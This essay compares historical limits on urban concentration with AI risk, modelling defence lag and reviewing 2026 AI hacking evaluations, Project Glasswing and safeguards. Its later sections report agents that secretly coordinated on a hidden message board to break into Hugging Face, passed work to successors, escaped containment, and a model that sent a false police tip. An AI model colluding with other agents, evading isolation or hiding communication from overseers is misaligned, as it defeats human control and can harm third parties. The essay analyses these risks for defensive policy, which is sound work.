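Within months of the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, some American scientists argued that large cities had become too dangerous to keep. One bomb could destroy the centre of a city, so they wanted people and factories to spread out before another country had atomic bombs.

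The physicist Leo Szilard told a Senate committee that relocating American industry and population would take ten years and cost $20 billion a year, according to *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*, a newspaper report from the time. The total of $200 billion was close to the annual output of the American economy then. He thought the Soviet Union could do the same in two or three years, and that the United States would therefore be at a disadvantage in an atomic arms race.

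The economists Jacob Marshak and Lawrence Klein and the physicist Edward Teller published a plan, "Dispersal of Cities and Industries", in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in April 1946. Ptak (2010), a bookseller who writes about the history of science, describes it with some disbelief. The plan involved building 20 million houses, putting industry underground and rerouting the whole country's infrastructure within ten years.

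The number of houses is less absurd than Ptak suggests. Americans built about 15 million homes in the 1950s without any such plan, many of them in suburbs. It would have been much harder to move the factories, railways and power stations, or to persuade people to live where the planners wanted.

Planners also considered changing the shape of cities. A city three miles square and a city one mile wide and nine miles long both cover nine square miles. A bomb that exploded over the centre and destroyed everything within 1.5 miles would destroy about 79% of the square city but only about 33% of the long one.

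The long city loses this advantage if bombs become more powerful. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its energy, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful destroys buildings up to about ten times as far away. In this example, a bomb 28 times as powerful as the first would be enough to destroy both cities completely. The hydrogen bomb the United States tested in 1952 was about 700 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

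Time's *The New Improved Attack* reported Teller's warning that it was unsound to think only about bombs of the existing type, because these were first attempts. His own plan for dispersal was vulnerable to that objection, because it would have taken at least ten years to carry out and the hydrogen bomb arrived in less than seven.

The federal government adopted a much smaller version. In August 1951 President Truman announced a policy of industrial dispersion, and Ptak (2015) found that the *Bulletin* covered the subject again that September. Officials offered tax relief and government contracts to encourage companies to build new defence plants some miles outside crowded industrial districts. They did not ask companies to move existing factories, and they promised not to build up one region at another's expense, because members of Congress from industrial areas feared job losses.

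By July 1952 American defence analysts had concluded that a general dispersal of cities was not feasible. They preferred to deter an attack by protecting the bombers that could retaliate. Americans did spread out over the following decades, but more because of cars, new roads and cheap mortgages than because of fear of the bomb. The old city centres also remained targets.

Nobody has dropped a nuclear weapon on an American city, so in hindsight the United States seems to have been right to save the money dispersal would have cost. Deterrence, luck or both may explain why no attack came. But the absence of an attack doesn't show how many people dispersal would have saved in a war, or whether it was reasonable in 1946 to leave so many people in a few obvious targets.

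### China's limits on migration

China enforced its limits far more effectively than the Tudors and Stuarts had. From the late 1950s, its household registration system (*hukou*) tied people to the place where they were registered. Officials worried about feeding, housing and employing large numbers of migrants. Villagers who moved to a city without permission could not get a grain ration there, which made it very hard to stay.

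Staying in the countryside did not protect people from China's famine of 1959–61. The government gave priority to feeding the cities, and most of the tens of millions who died lived in villages. However, Chinese cities largely avoided the shanty towns that grew around cities in many other poor countries.

Au and Henderson (2005), in *Are Chinese Cities Too Small?*, a working version of an article published the next year, estimated what the limits cost in lost output. They assumed that output per worker rises with a city's size up to some best size and then falls, like an upside-down U. It rises because larger cities have more varied suppliers and services. It falls because people spend longer travelling. In one version of their model, the labour left over after travel is

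L = N − aN^1.5

Here N is the number of workers and L is the labor left after time lost to commuting and similar local trips. The exponent is 1.5 because a city with four times as many workers is twice as wide, so each worker travels about twice as far. The share of time lost is therefore a√N. With Au and Henderson's estimate of a, workers lose about 11% of their time in a city with 100,000 workers, 25% with 500,000 and 49% with two million.

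The best size for a city depends on what it does, because cities that mostly provide services gain more from being large than cities that mostly manufacture. The table uses Au and Henderson's preferred version of the model for a city whose output is half manufacturing and half services. The best size for such a city is about 1.27 million workers, or roughly 2.5 million people.

| Workers in the city | Output per worker, compared with the best size |
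|---|---|
| 100,000 | 56% lower |
| 320,000 | 33% lower |
| 635,000 | 13% lower |
| 1,270,000 | Best size |
| 1,900,000 | 8% lower |
| 3,000,000 | 37% lower |

(The table converts Au and Henderson's logarithmic differences into percentages.)

A city half the best size loses more output per worker than one 50% larger than the best size, so on these figures a government unsure of the best size should let its cities grow slightly too big. Au and Henderson found that 51% to 63% of the 205 Chinese cities they studied were clearly too small in 1997, depending on the version of the model, and only 1% to 6% were clearly too large. They report losses in output per worker of 17% for the median city and 30% on average, or about 16% and 26% after conversion from logarithms.

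In a companion article, *How migration restrictions limit agglomeration and productivity in China*, Au and Henderson (2006) argue that the limits also kept rural industry too scattered to be productive. Would-be migrants, who could have earned far more in a city than on a farm, may have suffered most.

The estimates depend on several assumptions. For a more typical Chinese city, with more manufacturing, the best size could be anywhere from about 400,000 workers to nearly 1.3 million. Few cities in the data were very large, so the figures for oversized cities are especially uncertain. Au and Henderson also didn't compare cities with and without limits. They inferred that the limits were responsible because, in theory, cities grow to at least the best size when people can move freely.

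Tian, another economist, came closer to a direct comparison by studying China after it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Places that gained more from exports eased their restrictions on migrants, which contributed to economic growth.

This is the best evidence here that restricting cities can be a costly mistake. But it concerns the late twentieth century, when Chinese cities already had vaccines, antibiotics and building codes, and it measures output without accounting for deaths from disease or crime. A similar calculation for London in 1580 would have to subtract the deaths caused by living there. Au and Henderson wanted China to free migration, which would take time and let cities build what the newcomers needed. They did not recommend making every city much bigger at once.

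### Whether density spread COVID-19

In March 2020, as COVID-19 patients filled New York City's hospitals, the state's governor, Andrew Cuomo, wrote on Twitter, "There is a density level in NYC that is destructive." He demanded an immediate plan to reduce density. Many commentators took the city's outbreak as proof that crowding people together had been unwise.

The planning researchers Hamidi, Ewing and Sabouri (2020) followed 1,165 American metropolitan counties in *Longitudinal analyses of the relationship between development density and the COVID-19 morbidity*. They had earlier analyzed 913 of these counties, using data up to late May 2020. That earlier analysis separated a county's density from the total population of its metropolitan area, because a dense county can belong to a small metropolitan area and a huge metropolitan area can include low-density suburbs.

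Counties in larger metropolitan areas had higher rates of infection and death. After the researchers accounted for metropolitan size, denser counties had no more infections than others and fewer deaths, perhaps because they had better hospitals. The researchers concluded that connectedness matters more than density. That conclusion is less well supported than the results, because they used an area's population as their measure of connectedness within it. Their measure of connections with the rest of the world, the number of airline passengers, was associated with fewer infections. They also left out counties with no recorded deaths.

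Later work explains why early studies disagreed. Carozzi, Provenzano and Roth (2022), in *Urban density and COVID-19*, studied 1,759 urban counties throughout 2020. By early July, a county twice as dense as another had about 9% more deaths per resident, but by December there was no difference.

The virus reached dense places sooner. Doubling a county's density brought its first death forward by 5 to 11 days, depending on the method. A county whose outbreak starts earlier can have more deaths on a given date even if its outbreak is otherwise identical to another county's. Carozzi and colleagues therefore also compared counties 60 days after each one's tenth case, and found no clear effect of density on deaths.

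Density might still have seemed harmless because dense places differ in other ways, such as being richer. To reduce this problem, Carozzi and colleagues used features such as underground water, earthquake risk and soil drainage, which influenced where people settled long ago but should have little direct effect on a virus. They also tried population density in 1880. The results were much the same.

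People in denser counties did, however, cut back more on going to work. The average fall was about 41%, and a doubling of density was associated with a further fall of about 3 percentage points. People in denser counties were also younger, on average, and had better access to doctors. Dense places may have avoided extra deaths partly because people there gave up more of the contact that makes density worthwhile.

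Other research is just as mixed. *Review of Associations between Built Environment Characteristics and Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome* included 24 studies of density and COVID-19 infections. Eight found more infections in denser places, five found fewer, and eleven found no clear relationship. *Density or Connectivity*, a study of South Korea, cites research that linked density to infections in Israel but not in Italy.

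The scale at which density is measured also matters. Scientific American's *Population Density Does Not Doom Cities to Pandemic Dangers* notes that Manhattan is the densest of New York's five boroughs but had the lowest rates of COVID-19, while some less dense neighbourhoods in Queens and the Bronx had higher rates. Population per square mile is a poor guide to how many people share a bedroom or have to work beside strangers.

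Governments responded to Covid-19 in New York by temporarily closing offices, theatres and schools to reduce contact, without breaking up the city. People could lift these limits on concentration once they had a better defence, and vaccination began in the United States in December 2020. It would be odd to conclude from the lockdowns that restriction is always a mistake, or from the city's recovery that no restriction was needed.

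### Settlements that people left

People eventually abandoned some of the first crowded settlements. Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement in what is now Turkey, was occupied from about 7100 to 5950 BCE. Its mud-brick houses stood so close together that many people walked over their neighbours' roofs and climbed down ladders to get home. Larsen, Knüsel and colleagues (2019), in *Bioarchaeology of Neolithic Çatalhöyük Reveals Fundamental Transitions in Health, Mobility, and Lifestyle*, put its peak population at 3,500 to 8,000. More recent estimates reported in *But some were more equal than others* range from several hundred to perhaps a few thousand.

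Life there was dirty and sometimes violent. People regularly replastered their floors and walls, but the remains of the houses contain human and animal faeces, and animal pens and rubbish heaps stood next door. Of 93 skulls that Larsen and colleagues examined, 25 had healed fractures, and 12 people had been injured more than once. The wounds match hard clay balls found at the site, which attackers may have thrown with slings. Injuries became more common when the settlement was most crowded.

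Crowding explains the evidence about infection less well. Infection can leave a layer of new bone on the shin. The share of people with this new bone was 33% in the early period, 26% when the population peaked and 19% as it declined. If crowding had been the main cause, the share should have been highest at the population peak. Larsen and colleagues suggest that poor living conditions explain the early figure and that lower population density explains the last one. They found no signs of tuberculosis or leprosy, and adults were about as tall as other early farmers. Wood's warning that quick deaths leave no mark on bone applies here too.

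Anthropologist R. Alexander Bentley gives disease a larger role, suggesting in Live Science's *World's early mega-settlements mysteriously collapsed* that at places like Çatalhöyük it may eventually have outweighed the benefits of living close together. This is possible, but the animal infections in Sikora's survey of ancient DNA first appear well over a thousand years after people left the main site. The survey could have missed tuberculosis, so it can't rule out Bentley's idea.

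People might also have left because the climate was becoming drier and nearby wood and grazing land were running short. Leg bones from the later periods show that both adults and children were walking further. Birth rates fell, and some families moved away. But settled life continued. According to *Variable kinship patterns in Neolithic Anatolia revealed by ancient genomes*, people lived on a smaller mound at the same site until the middle of the sixth millennium BCE, by which time the place had supported a crowded settlement for longer than many modern cities have existed.

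The Trypillia people of what is now Ukraine tried a different layout between about 4000 and 3400 BCE, building settlements of up to 320 hectares, more than twenty times the area of Çatalhöyük's main mound. One of these, Nebelivka, had almost 1,500 houses in 14 quarters, most with their own assembly house. Archaeologists don't know how many of the houses people occupied at once. Some of these settlements may have held 10,000 people, or only a few thousand who used different parts at different times.

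In *Modelling cultural responses to disease spread in Neolithic Trypillia mega-settlements*, Bentley, Carrignon and colleagues built a computer model to test whether this layout could have slowed disease. Each house is susceptible, infected or recovered, and a recovered house can become susceptible again. Households often have contact with others in their own quarter. They have a small chance, q, of contact with those in another quarter, and that chance falls with distance.

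In a modelled settlement of ten quarters with 20 houses each, a disease persisted in every quarter when q, a measure of how often people visited other quarters, was 1% or 10%. When q was 0.1%, the disease stayed within a couple of quarters. On the actual plan of Nebelivka, the danger rose abruptly once q passed about 1%. Below that, many outbreaks died out. A small change in how often people visited other quarters could therefore have made a large difference to the spread of disease.

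The model mainly covers diseases that spread through shared food. Airborne infections would cross between quarters more easily. The Trypillia people also deliberately burned about two-thirds of the houses at Nebelivka, which would have killed pests. Neither the layout nor the burning shows that they were trying to prevent disease, and Bentley and colleagues leave open whether disease was why people later scattered into smaller settlements. If the model is right, though, people could have kept many of the benefits of a large settlement by limiting contact between its parts. A sandbox that screens what AI agents exchange with the outside world works on the same principle.

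Disease doesn't explain every abandoned city. *Infection, Disease, and Biosocial Processes at the End of the Indus Civilization* reports signs of infection in only 4.5% of skeletons from the period when Harappa, a major Indus city, was flourishing. Crowding alone is therefore unlikely to explain the city's later decline.

### Reasoning from the cities that lasted

People who cite the history of cities usually choose London, New York, Boston or Tokyo, which all recovered from their disasters. Drawing conclusions from these cities while overlooking the ones that didn't recover is survivorship bias.

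Suppose 100 towns each face a 10% chance per century of a disaster that empties them for good. After a thousand years, about 35 remain (100 × 0.9^10). If the chance is 20%, about 11 remain. In both cases, a historian who studies only the remaining towns will find that every one recovered from every disaster it faced. The historian can't tell from those towns whether the risk was 10% or 20%, or whether there was any risk of permanent loss at all, without also digging up the abandoned ones.

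The list of great fires in Crawford's essay is skewed toward cities that recovered. A town that burned down and never recovered couldn't later adopt brick walls and hydrants, so it wouldn't appear in a history of how cities stopped burning.

For fire and plague, the bias is probably modest. London kept growing through its plagues, and historians know of few large cities that people abandoned because of a fire or an epidemic alone. War, drought, exhausted land and shifting rivers or trade routes account for many more. The bias matters more for the general claim that people can build defences against whatever dangers concentration brings. The people of Çatalhöyük, for example, never found a way to sustain a large settlement as the land dried out and wood ran short.

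An abandoned city isn't necessarily a human disaster, however. Archaeologists can see that the houses emptied, but often can't tell whether the residents died or moved somewhere better. If they moved, leaving may have been a sensible defence, but it depended on having somewhere else to go. We would overestimate the danger of cities if we counted every ruin as a failure, and underestimate it if we counted only the cities that survived.

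Successful limits are also easy to overlook. London's bans are famous because the city grew anyway. Hardly anyone writes about the epidemics avoided by a town that managed to stay small, or the wages its people missed out on.

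## Whether defences can keep pace with AI

London could wait decades for sewers because no cholera epidemic was going to end the city. Whether people can afford a similar wait with AI depends on how long it lasts and on what could go wrong in the meantime. A simple model combines the two. Suppose serious AI incidents happen r times a year, the defence lag is L years, and each incident has a probability p of causing an irrecoverable loss. If the incidents are independent, the chance of getting through the lag is

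(1 − p)^(rL)

The table uses an assumed rate of two incidents a year. With a lag of ten years and a p of 1%, people have to get through 20 incidents, and their chance of doing so is 0.99^20, or about 82%. With a lag of one year, it is about 98%. The last column uses a lag of 33 years, the time between London's first cholera epidemic and its new sewers.

| Probability p | Lag of 1 year | Lag of 10 years | Lag of 33 years |
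|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 98% | 94% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 52% |
| 5% | 90% | 36% | 3% |

The row with p = 0 represents cities. In this case humanity always survives, however long the defence takes, though a great many people may die before it is in place.

When p is small, the chance of disaster is roughly p × r × L, so halving any one of the three roughly halves the risk. A pause on more powerful models should lower r or p, while faster defensive research lowers L. With two incidents a year (r) and a p of 1%, a 99% chance of avoiding disaster requires a lag (L) of no more than six months.

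This model is too simple in several ways. The probability p will probably change as AI becomes more capable. If it started at 0.1% and doubled every year, the chance of getting through five years would be about 94%, but the chance of getting through ten would be only about 8%. The lag may start again whenever a new AI model brings a new hazard. Also, r and L aren't independent, because people often build defences in response to incidents, so a quiet year may leave them less prepared. The model also counts only irrecoverable losses, so a decade of ruinous but survivable attacks would count as a complete success.

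### How quickly attacks are improving

The best evidence comes from hacking, because researchers can measure how well AI attacks a computer network and how quickly people repair one. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was the first to take over its simulated company network, The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed it in three of ten attempts.

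That network was small and weakly defended, so AISI built harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 to break in, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI's chief executive had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

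AISI ran these tests with the models' safeguards off, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Zero Energy's network was well secured, but nobody was defending it, whereas a real company might notice an intruder within 15 hours. The low price also helps defenders, since a company could pay $168 to attack its own network and find its weaknesses, although it would then have to fix them.

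OpenAI can put safeguards on a model it runs itself, but nobody can enforce them on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as good at hacking as the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027.

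Safeguards on closed models are imperfect too. OpenAI reports that when testers tried to trick GPT-6 Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting at least one request through. OpenAI also monitors accounts it considers risky, so a person who keeps trying may lose access before succeeding.

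Real attacks rose more slowly than these tests might suggest. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November experts had not seen a rise in attacks to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government agency that helps organisations defend their computers, announced "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that none of the weaknesses were new. Attackers were using cheap open models to exploit them faster and on a larger scale.

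This supports the argument from cities fairly well, because defences against familiar weaknesses already exist. Organisations need to adopt them, as London's landlords once needed to connect their houses to the sewers. It is less reassuring about the future, because the models that broke into Zero Energy found routes that nobody had planted.

### What defenders have done with the same models

An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working method of using it. In June 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen tests to see how much Mythos Preview had improved on earlier models. It was about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, but public evidence was unclear on whether it had become better at finding flaws in practice. Defenders benefit most from finding flaws, because they can then repair them. Exploits mainly help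 attackers, though a defender may need one to prove that a flaw is worth fixing urgently.

Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start with Project Glasswing, which began in April and let selected organisations check their own software with Mythos Preview before the public could use a similar model. About 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June, according to Davison's *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (2026). By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

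People have fixed far fewer, at least among the flaws that outsiders can count. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, examines Anthropic's public record of flaws in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. It counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217, or 0.6%, as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Some reports also waste maintainers' time. The team behind curl, a common tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner.

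Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies that part of this criticism misreads Anthropic's figures. The public record leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco found and quietly repaired in their own products, so the true number of repairs is higher, perhaps much higher. But large companies can pay engineers to work through a long list of flaws, whereas a volunteer may have one evening a week. AI has made flaws much easier to find, so the slowest step is now checking and repairing them.

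Publishing a software repair can help attackers, because anyone who compares the new code with the old can see what was wrong. Developers of open-source software often publish the corrected code before most users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, showed that an open-weight model could turn such repairs to a web browser into working attacks before users had the update. The browser's developers can respond by sending updates sooner, but a hospital that must test each update on its equipment can't always install it the same day.

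Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks AI will favour attackers for now because defenders can't use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker doesn't care if an AI agent crashes a few machines, but a bank would have to be sure its automated defender won't lock out customers. Londoners knew how to dig drains for years before they agreed who should pay for them, and defenders now face a similar mix of technical and political problems.

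After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The advice combines faster defence with a limit on concentration. A factory that takes its control system off the internet loses some convenience, but attackers on another continent can no longer reach that system directly.

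### The Hugging Face break-in as a crowd

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest example so far of AI concentration. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work independently on a difficult security test. About 1,200 agents found one another on a secret message board, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and formed a hierarchy in which some assigned work to others. The attack lasted several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

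The number of agents mattered less than their ability to communicate. The 1,200 agents had no contact with each other while isolated, but sharing a board created 719,400 possible pairs. People in a town can maintain only a limited number of relationships, but an agent that posts a discovery on a board can reach every agent that reads it. The board also preserved what the agents learned. One agent that had nearly used up its computing budget handed its work to a successor with more, so the group could continue after individual agents stopped.

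Agents could also use such a board to share repairs, so contact between them, as in a city, can be both useful and dangerous. But contact undermines the model's assumption of independence. If one agent finds a way around a restriction and tells 1,199 others, one failure can become hundreds almost at once.

Limiting contact between agents should therefore help, as living in separate quarters might have helped at Nebelivka. But the agents at OpenAI were already supposed to be separate. Researchers who studied the incident doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar ones as agents become more capable, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

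### How long it takes to notice and respond

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the company's current layers of defence. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also monitors most uses of its models, including every internal use that involves tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). OpenAI adopted this layered approach, known as defence in depth, partly because the July incident had shown that isolating the agents was not enough.

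Four months is a very short lag compared with those of cities, but it counts as a lag in the sense defined here only if the new defences work. In September, one repair proved incomplete when a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The November measures may do better, but a few weeks without a known escape is too short a time to show that they will.

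The ability to stop a model in 35 seconds helps only after someone or something notices a problem. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked it as spam, so it did little harm, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it. The police called the delay "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. If the tip had convincingly named an innocent person, two months would have been long enough for an investigation or an arrest.

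Laws take longer. The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties for companies with high-risk AI systems, including many used in hiring, lending and policing. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021. Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026, but amendments that July postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies and regulators may need the extra time to prepare workable standards. These duties wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, since they mostly concern other uses of AI. But their timetable shows that even a government that starts early can take more than six years to put a defensive institution into operation.

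The defence lag for AI therefore ranges from seconds to years, depending on the hazard. A company can halt a training run immediately and change its own rules within months. Persuading thousands of organisations to install fixes takes longer, and creating a new legal system takes longer still. In practice, the slowest essential step determines the lag, L. If a company can fix a model in a day but takes two months to notice the fault, speeding up the fix will hardly help.

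### What survivable incidents reveal about p

Nobody has a good estimate of p, and the incident count doesn't provide one, partly because people disagree on which incidents are serious. In the summer of 2026, according to Martin, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Counting all of these as serious would put r well above two a year. But a broader definition also lowers p, because it adds many minor incidents. The risk depends on r times p.

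Survival doesn't provide an estimate either. If p were 1%, people would get through 100 incidents without an irrecoverable loss about 37% of the time. At 3%, they would do so about 5% of the time. A record of 100 survivable incidents is therefore decent evidence that p is below 3%, but weak evidence that it is below 1%. The record also covers only the systems that caused those incidents, which may be much less capable than next year's. Like a list of cities that recovered from fires, it would leave out any irrecoverable loss, because nobody would be around to record it.

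Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, because reactor meltdowns are too rare to estimate the risk from by counting them. They study near misses and work out which protections failed and how many were left. Developers could do the same for AI, provided they report near misses. OpenAI has also proposed safety cases for training its most advanced models. These are structured, evidence-based arguments about what could go wrong and why the protections should hold. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls them an aspiration and acknowledges how difficult it is to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

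### Whether the balance between attack and defence changes

Some people think history is a better guide than these recent incidents. The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the offence–defence balance rarely changes. Weapons have improved enormously over the past six centuries, yet the share of people who die in wars shows no clear long-run trend. If new technology regularly gave attackers a lasting advantage, we might expect that share to have risen.

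This stability has a plausible explanation. A country that invents a better weapon can expect its rivals to copy it, so it has to find a defence against its own invention. Similarly, a software company can use the same model as its attackers, and once it repairs a flaw, it removes that flaw for everyone who installs the update. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, discusses the wave of critical flaws disclosed in October, which some called "Black October". He takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign of "the system working", and expects the surge to level off eventually, though not soon.

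War deaths, however, are a poor measure of the balance between attack and defence. In the First World War, defenders on the Western Front had such an advantage that neither side could break through for years, and millions died. A swift conquest can kill far fewer people and still destroy the losing state. Attackers have often succeeded in taking territory. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now cover about 30% of the world's land, and they acquired much of it by conquest.

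A stable average can also hide a dangerous period. Suppose p is zero for nine years and 10% for one year, with two incidents every year. The chance of getting through the decade is 81%, almost the same as with a steady p of 1%. Other people later learned to resist armies like the one that defeated the Aztecs, but that didn't help the Aztecs. If AI gives attackers a large advantage for only a year, defences that catch up afterwards may come too late.

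The need to defend against its own weapons restrains a government but might not restrain an AI. A country that released a deadly virus would endanger its own population, while an AI that no longer depended on people could release one without endangering itself. This argument applies only to an AI that wants to harm people and can survive without them, but in that case it removes the main reason to expect the historical pattern to continue.

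Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in everyday security depends partly on how the attack works. If a company has 50 systems that are each 99% likely to resist an attack, and they fail independently, an attacker who needs only one to fail has about a 39% chance of success. But an attack like the one in The Last Ones takes 32 steps, and defenders with even a 5% chance of noticing each step would catch the attacker about 81% of the time. Nobody was watching Zero Energy, so the results don't show how much monitoring would help. Defenders would have fewer chances to notice an AI that completed the steps quickly or disguised them.

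The historical evidence gives some reason to expect software defenders to catch up with attackers, because they can use the same AI models and fix a flaw permanently. It gives much less reason for confidence about hazards such as engineered diseases, because people cannot be made immune overnight.

### Who controls a strong defence

Someone has to decide who gets the best defensive tools first. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes Project Glasswing as a "differential access program" that gave Mythos Preview to a few major technology companies. This was a sensible way to protect widely used software quickly, but it also let one company choose which others could find their flaws before attackers did. A small software firm outside the programme was like a poor London parish before 1829, which relied on its own watchmen while richer neighbours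 hired better ones.

Anthropic has since widened access for vetted security teams, according to The Hacker News, but the company still decides who gets it. Open-weight models avoid this problem because volunteers can run them without anyone's permission, but attackers can too. This is why the people who worry most about terrorists getting powerful AI often want to restrict open models.

Acting fully on that worry would lead to a much larger concentration of power. If nobody can defend against some of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, the only protection would be to stop people from getting an AI that could discover them. A government that enforced this everywhere would need to know who has powerful computers and be able to stop them, which would require an advantage over everyone it was policing. Two or more governments could share the task, but everyone else would still have to trust them.

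People who accept this trade sometimes argue that the result might be tolerable. If AI makes goods and services extremely cheap, rulers could give everyone a comfortable life at little cost, so only a few rulers would need to care slightly about other people. That is possible, but nobody could force them to do it. Nineteenth-century ratepayers could easily afford drains but often preferred lower taxes until poorer people got the vote. Rulers who control every powerful AI would have less reason to share the vote, because they would not need other people's work or military service.

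A monopoly on defence could also cause an irrecoverable loss. The people under it would be alive, but if they could not remove their rulers, they might never be able to correct a serious mistake. In the model, a central authority could lower p for engineered diseases while raising it for tyranny. Buterin's plan to spread control over AI chips among several bodies is meant to avoid this trade-off. It would work only if those bodies remained independent of each other and enough of them could agree to act in a real emergency.

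Many defences don't need this much power. A government that pays volunteers to repair open-source software, or requires AI companies to report escapes, gains little control over anyone. The danger of concentrated power is mostly a reason to build such defences early, while ordinary institutions can still handle the hazards.

### Evidence that would favour each side

The two sides disagree partly about things people will be able to observe within a year or two. The table lists results that should make someone more confident in building defences while AI advances, and results that should make them more willing to slow AI down.

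| What to watch | Favours building defences as AI advances | Favours holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws | Users get repairs before attackers can exploit the flaws | The backlog of unrepaired flaws keeps growing |
| Tests like Zero Energy | Models usually fail once defenders can respond | Models succeed against alert defenders |
| Real attacks | Damage levels off while open models improve | Attackers defeat organisations that had done the basics well |
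| Agents that break rules | Companies' own monitors catch them within minutes | Outsiders discover them weeks later |
| The worst incident each year | It stays within one company and people can reverse it | It spreads further and is harder to reverse |

The row on the worst incident gives the best evidence about p, so people who fear an irrecoverable loss should give it the most weight. A fall in ordinary cybercrime would be only weak evidence that anyone could contain a much more capable AI. Someone who puts p near zero can reasonably give more weight to the other rows.

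The gap between closed and open models also gives defenders a rough deadline. If they learn of a new danger when a closed model first shows it, they have about six or seven months before people can download a model that poses the same danger without safeguards. Browser makers can easily meet that deadline. The volunteers who maintain open-source software have not met it so far, judging by the 217 fixes Anthropic had recorded seven months after Project Glasswing began. Where defenders need more time, developers could delay publishing the weights of comparable models until the defenders are ready.
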